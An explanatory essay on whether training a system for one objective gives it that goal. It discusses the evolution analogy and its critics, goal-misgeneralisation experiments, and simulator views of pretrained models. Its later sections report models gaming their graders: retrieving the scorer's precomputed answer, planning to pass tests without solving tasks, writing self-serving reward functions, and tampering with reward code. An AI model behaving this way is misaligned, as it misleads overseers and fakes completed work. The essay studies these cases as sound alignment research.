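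$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if it reaches something red}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a maze with a blue door and a red vase, an agent that learned the second objective would skilfully find its way to the vase. Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its own objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it on some other inputs. The training data underdetermine the objective, as in the addition example, where the remainder rule gave the right answer for every sum in the data.

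### The argument from contraception

The argument from human evolution goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People don't aim at inclusive genetic fitness, and they use contraception even when it lowers their fitness.

Therefore a system trained for X need not want X.

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes what people would be like if the second premise were false. They would have sex only to reproduce, so never with birth control. They would eat only because they had worked out that reproduction requires food.

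Hubinger and colleagues make modest use of the argument. They treat evolution as the selection process and human brains as systems that search for ways to reach their own goals. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules of thumb that selection built in. Humans can work out entirely new actions, such as building computers, and some of these actions score poorly on fitness, possibly including the decision not to have children. They warn in a footnote that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny, and call it evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof.

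According to Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want outside those conditions. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. Soares concluded on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "you don't get what you train for", after arguing that inventions such as Oreos and Doritos turned a small difference between what people pursued and what selection favoured into a large one.

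One case, such as evolution, is enough to show that an optimization process can produce a system whose goals differ from the process's objective. It supports the prediction that AI systems will usually end up with unintended goals only if AI training resembles evolution in whatever caused that difference. Most of the criticism concerns this resemblance.

### Whether selection had a target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, disputes the first premise. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. When soot darkened English cities, selection favoured dark peppered moths over light ones, and when the air became cleaner, it favoured light ones again. Describing both periods as "selection for fitness" hides this reversal.

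He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light moths. She starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. All the light moths get to breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of its genes, the "light" version of the colour gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, and the "dark" version from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore

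$$\frac{5400}{120} = 45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2600}{80} = 32.5$$

The breeder was aiming for light moths. The fitness figures measure how strongly her choices favoured those moths, so it would be odd to say that she was aiming for high fitness.

Sotala thinks people still pursue most of what selection favoured in their ancestors, including caring for their children. In one 2022 survey he cites, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. Contraception also changed less than the argument suggests, because some hunter-gatherers already limited family size by infanticide or neglect. Wanting sex was therefore never enough to produce surviving children. He concludes that developers who train an AI system consistently for one thing should expect it to keep pursuing that thing more reliably than humans pursue fitness.

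One reader answered that some sperm donors have had hundreds of children with little effort, yet almost no other men try it, even if they understand how much it would increase their fitness. Sotala replied that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured donating to one. That explains the behaviour well, but Sotala thereby concedes the second premise, since a person who had fitness as a goal wouldn't need ancestors who had donated.

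Another reader pointed out that old drives can lead to new actions. Fear of death, curiosity and concern for others are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. An AI system that keeps the drives it acquired in training could still do things that nobody anticipated. Sotala answered that people long ago would have recognised the motive and probably cheered for the doctors.

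His account of selection is right about what changes from one environment to the next, but it shows less of a difference between evolution and AI training than he suggests. The formula for the loss stays the same throughout pretraining, while the skills that lower it change from placing commas to solving murder mysteries. Likewise, the definition of fitness stays the same while the favoured colour changes. At any moment, both processes strengthen particular traits or computations. This makes it less surprising that people don't aim at fitness, and gives no special reason to expect a model to aim at low loss.

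Sotala accepts a weaker version of the argument, that a system's behaviour may drift by some unknown amount when its circumstances change. He rejects the claim that human history shows such a change is catastrophic by default.

### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, accepts that human values have diverged from reproductive fitness but thinks the reason doesn't apply to AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues mainly against the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly become far more general while its good behaviour fails to keep up. He bases both this argument and his argument about goals on the point that evolution works on two levels.

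Natural selection acts on the genome, while each brain does its own learning. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. When the animal dies, most of its learning is lost, and selection slightly changes the mix of genes in the next generation. Selection couldn't discourage a liking for ice cream because no ancestor ate it, whereas developers who notice an unwanted behaviour can train against it directly.

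Pope also rejects the usual description of humans as trained in the ancestral environment and "deployed" in the modern one. He argues that a person born today starts learning from scratch in today's environment. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two training runs on different data, and we should expect them to differ more than a single trained system does when its inputs change.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argues that fitness does supervise human culture, because cultures that are bad at reproduction tend to shrink. Monastic communities, for instance, limited their own size. This supervision worked better when culture changed slowly, and it has not kept modern culture aligned with fitness. So goals can diverge even when a selection process is present, if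 it is too weak or too slow.

Mowshowitz doesn't find the idea of separate training runs reassuring either. If people's values depend mainly on the details of what they learn and how, an AI system's values will presumably depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

He then argues that if humans had turned out to pursue their genetic fitness consciously, we would surely be more optimistic about AI, so the opposite observation must make us somewhat less optimistic. Pope replies that an observation is evidence for a general tendency only if it would be less likely without that tendency, and he thinks evolution's two levels would have produced the human outcome anyway.

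Bayes' rule shows how both can be partly right. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that training processes in general tend to produce systems with other goals, and $C$ the observation that people don't aim at fitness. Suppose $G$ starts at 0.5, $P(C \mid G)$ is 0.99, and $P(C \mid \neg G)$ is 0.9 because of the two levels. Then

$$P(G \mid C) = \frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.9} \approx 0.52$$

If people had turned out to pursue fitness, the probability of $G$ would have dropped to $0.01/(0.01 + 0.1) \approx 0.09$. So Mowshowitz is right that the opposite observation would have been important, but Pope can still be right that the actual one hardly matters. How much the actual observation matters depends on how likely people were to use contraception even if most training processes instil their objectives well.

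Pope's distinction is strongest for pretraining, where the data supply a correct answer for every token. It is weaker for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before a program checks the final answer. Some readers have compared this long stretch without feedback to an animal's lifetime. The comparison isn't exact, because the model keeps its parameters from one problem to the next, and the training update can change the probability of every token it wrote. But a reward for the final answer doesn't show which of those tokens came from a motive the developers wanted.

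Paul Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders can watch for unwanted traits and respond. He thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness, they would probably be friendly across the range of situations they now face. This precedent is more hopeful, although breeders can select only for behaviour they can check.

### Eight billion humans

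Jacob Cannell, another critic, thinks the argument gets the result of human evolution backwards. If fitness means the number of copies of an organism's genes, humans are an enormous success. By his estimate, humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He compares complaining that people don't consciously maximise fitness to objecting to one component of a machine that works extremely well. Several overlapping motives, such as desire, affection and pride in one's family line, may produce more descendants than a single explicit goal would.

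His opponents reply that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not those genes make the population larger. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than everyone else, but reduces everyone's offspring by 20 per cent once the whole population has it. The gene will spread, and the population will end up with $1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$ times as many offspring as before. The number of humans is therefore a poor measure of how closely people's behaviour matches what natural selection favours.

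Cannell also doubts that falling short of the maximum counts as failure. The richest person in the world owns only a small fraction of its wealth, yet nobody says that person has failed at being rich. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every childless person as a failure of evolution. But it doesn't address whether people have fitness as a goal, because a system can score well on an objective without representing it, as the bottle cap does.

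Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A lot of people want kids*, a page on their book's website, that people have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like, including sex without reproduction. If people could one day give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives, many might do so, and might have children without DNA. An AI system that cared about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness might pursue something that resembles kindness but that no human would want. The comparison makes the worry clear, but a guess about what people would do with a future technology is weak evidence for it.

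Both sides accept that rewarding a system for X doesn't guarantee that it will want X. They also mostly accept that it could come to want X, since a few people do try to have as many descendants as possible. They disagree about how often ordinary training produces the intended goal, and about how large and harmful the differences are when it doesn't. Experiments on AI systems are a better way to find out than more cases from biology.

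### Agents that learned something else

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

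This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but the rewarded behaviour doesn't. Throughout training, the coin had been at the right-hand end, so rewarding the agent for reaching one also rewarded it for reaching the other. Putting the coin in a random place in even a few per cent of the training levels reduced the problem considerably. This also supports Pope's view that developers can correct a goal if they know which situations to include in training.

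In a similar maze experiment, an agent drawn as a mouse had always found cheese in the top right corner during training, and it kept going there after the researchers moved the cheese. The designers wanted it to find the cheese, but in Pope's reading, training had reinforced trips to the top right, so the mouse's behavior was consistent with its training. If this reading is right, a full record of training would make a system's goals easier to predict, though nobody can inspect every action a large model took.

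Running to the right establishes only a behavioural objective. The agent might represent the end of the level as a destination, or it might just have a habit of moving right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese placed near the top right corner. Eleven of the network's channels, or groups of internal values, tracked where the cheese was, and changing these values could partly redirect the mouse to a chosen place. The mouse also tended to go to the corner, and whether it went there or to the cheese depended on the maze. The network therefore had several goals for different contexts, and at least one of them was a representation that affected the mouse's route.

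Researchers at DeepMind found that language models can also learn the wrong rule from examples. In 2022, they gave the model Gopher example dialogues in which a helper works out sums and asks for the value of any unknown letter. All the examples had two unknowns. Given a sum with none, such as 6 + 2, the model sometimes asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first".

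More recent work has tried to choose training situations that separate such goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent loses little by failing in rare levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1 per cent of the total reward. The paper proposes finding levels with high regret, meaning a large difference between the agent's reward and the best possible one, and training on those more often. In simple grid worlds this made agents more likely to pursue the intended goal, but it didn't always succeed. It can also only help if the range of possible levels includes the unusual situation.

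### Reward as a target

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against assuming that a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to want the reward itself. The reward sets how strongly training reinforces a response, but it need not appear in the model's input. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting tastes the biscuit and can come to want more. The word "reward" is misleading for a language model, which normally receives nothing comparable.

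Turner therefore expects a trained system to have whatever motives the reinforced behaviour happened to strengthen. The system might be motivated to maximise the same quantity as the training program, but the gradient does not guarantee this. Some experiments also suggest that the reward can matter less than the data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour could perform well even when their rewards were all zero or had the wrong sign.

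There is still a reason why training might favour attention to the grader. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of coding tasks honestly, and in one task out of ten the tests have a flaw that would let any program pass. A model that looks for such flaws passes

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82$$

of the tasks, slightly more than an honest model. If the flaws vary from task to task, no single trick will exploit them all. Asking "What will the grader check?" would work in every case, so training can strengthen that general question even though the developers wanted working code.

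Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that models attend to their graders. OpenAI's researchers monitored a model's written reasoning while it trained on programming tasks, and found it openly planning to make tests pass without solving the problem. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had searched through a running program for the answer the scoring code had already computed, and returned it as its own. METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time, so ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain the behaviour. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents which attacked another company during an evaluation seemed mainly motivated by finding out how the scorer worked.

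*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) tested whether models trained to cheat on some tasks also cheat on others. The researchers fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as filling a poem with whichever words a crude scoring rule counted. The models then cheated in new settings. They tended to prefer less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high score. These choices weren't in the examples, so it is less likely that the models had learned only a collection of separate tricks.

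A model that prefers an easy grader may be aiming for a high score, trying to appear successful, or playing the part of someone who cheats on tests. In the inoculation experiments, giving the model permission to exploit the tests reduced its wider misbehaviour, which fits the last explanation better than a fixed goal of getting reward.

A more direct test is whether a model will change its reward when it has never practised doing so. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming a task, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, while a version without the training never did so in 100,000 trials. The training made tampering more likely, but a system whose main goal was reward should have altered the code far more often, unless it failed to notice the opportunity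 or expected to be caught.

These results are consistent with Turner's main claim, because he denied only that training for reward automatically produces a desire for it. They contradict a stronger reading of his title, that models would ignore their graders. The outcome seems to depend on how often exploits succeed during training and how the prompt presents them.

### Whether a pretrained model wants to predict

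During pretraining there is no reward to seize and no grader to deceive, so any desire to predict would have to show up in some other way. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, argues that people mistakenly look for a base model's goals in the network rather than in the characters it writes, which the essay calls simulacra. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern how a scene develops without favouring anyone in it. The characters can have goals, which may be unrelated to prediction.

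If a base model is given the opening of a story about a chess player who is desperate to win, it writes a character who tries to win. If the story is about a father letting his daughter beat him, it writes a character who tries to lose. The model is predicting text in both cases. Janus remarks that GPT doesn't seem to have a preference about which character it writes, or about whether the scene ends and the character disappears. If the network had a strong goal of its own, we would expect to see signs of that goal across very different stories.

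A model that aimed for low loss could easily get it when writing freely by repeating one word forever, because such text is almost perfectly predictable. Small models do sometimes get stuck in loops like this, but mainly when the program always picks the most probable token, so the sampling rule is enough to explain them. Pope adds that if a prompt tells a model it can influence which texts go into its future training data, it chooses as the character in the prompt would, rather than simply picking the texts that are easiest to predict. He compares prediction in a language model to water flowing downhill, which ends up with low gravitational energy but never digs out a lake bed to get lower still.

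People also predict what they are about to see, but nobody sits in a dark room all day to make their predictions more accurate. Pope later admitted that this overstates the case, since people can come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. Still, if human brains do learn by prediction, then learning this way needn't produce a strong desire to predict well.

The loss depends only on the model's predictions, so it can't settle whether the model wants low loss. But such a desire seems unlikely, because it would be an extra goal with no benefit during pretraining. The training text is already written, and nothing the model does can make it easier to predict. This argument depends on an assumption about inductive bias, though, and nobody has found or ruled out such a goal inside a large model.

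*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues (2023), examines what would follow if a pretrained model were a predictor with no goals of its own. You might get good research from such a model by giving it the title page of an excellent paper from the future and letting it continue. But the model would also have to predict who wrote the paper. If the most likely author, by the model's estimate, were a hostile AI system, an accurate continuation would be what that system would write. The danger would come from the predicted author, and a better predictor could simulate a more capable one.

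A second problem arises when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers read a model's forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the forecast is 30 per cent, some of them withdraw their money and the bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing. If it is 99 per cent, they panic and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected loss is 0.61 nats for the first and 0.06 for the second. A system that aimed at low loss would therefore choose the second. A system that aimed only at accuracy would have no reason to favour either, though it might still give the second. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome, because the forecast doesn't change the text, but training on outcomes that the model had influenced could.

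Later training makes it harder to distinguish the network from the characters it writes. Developers use this training to make one character, the helpful assistant, appear almost every time. The models that became broadly malicious after learning to write insecure code may have done so because the examples changed which character the network was writing. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computation led to reward, whether or not it belongs to a character. If an agent keeps looking for the scorer when its role changes, that habit is better attributed to the network than to a character.
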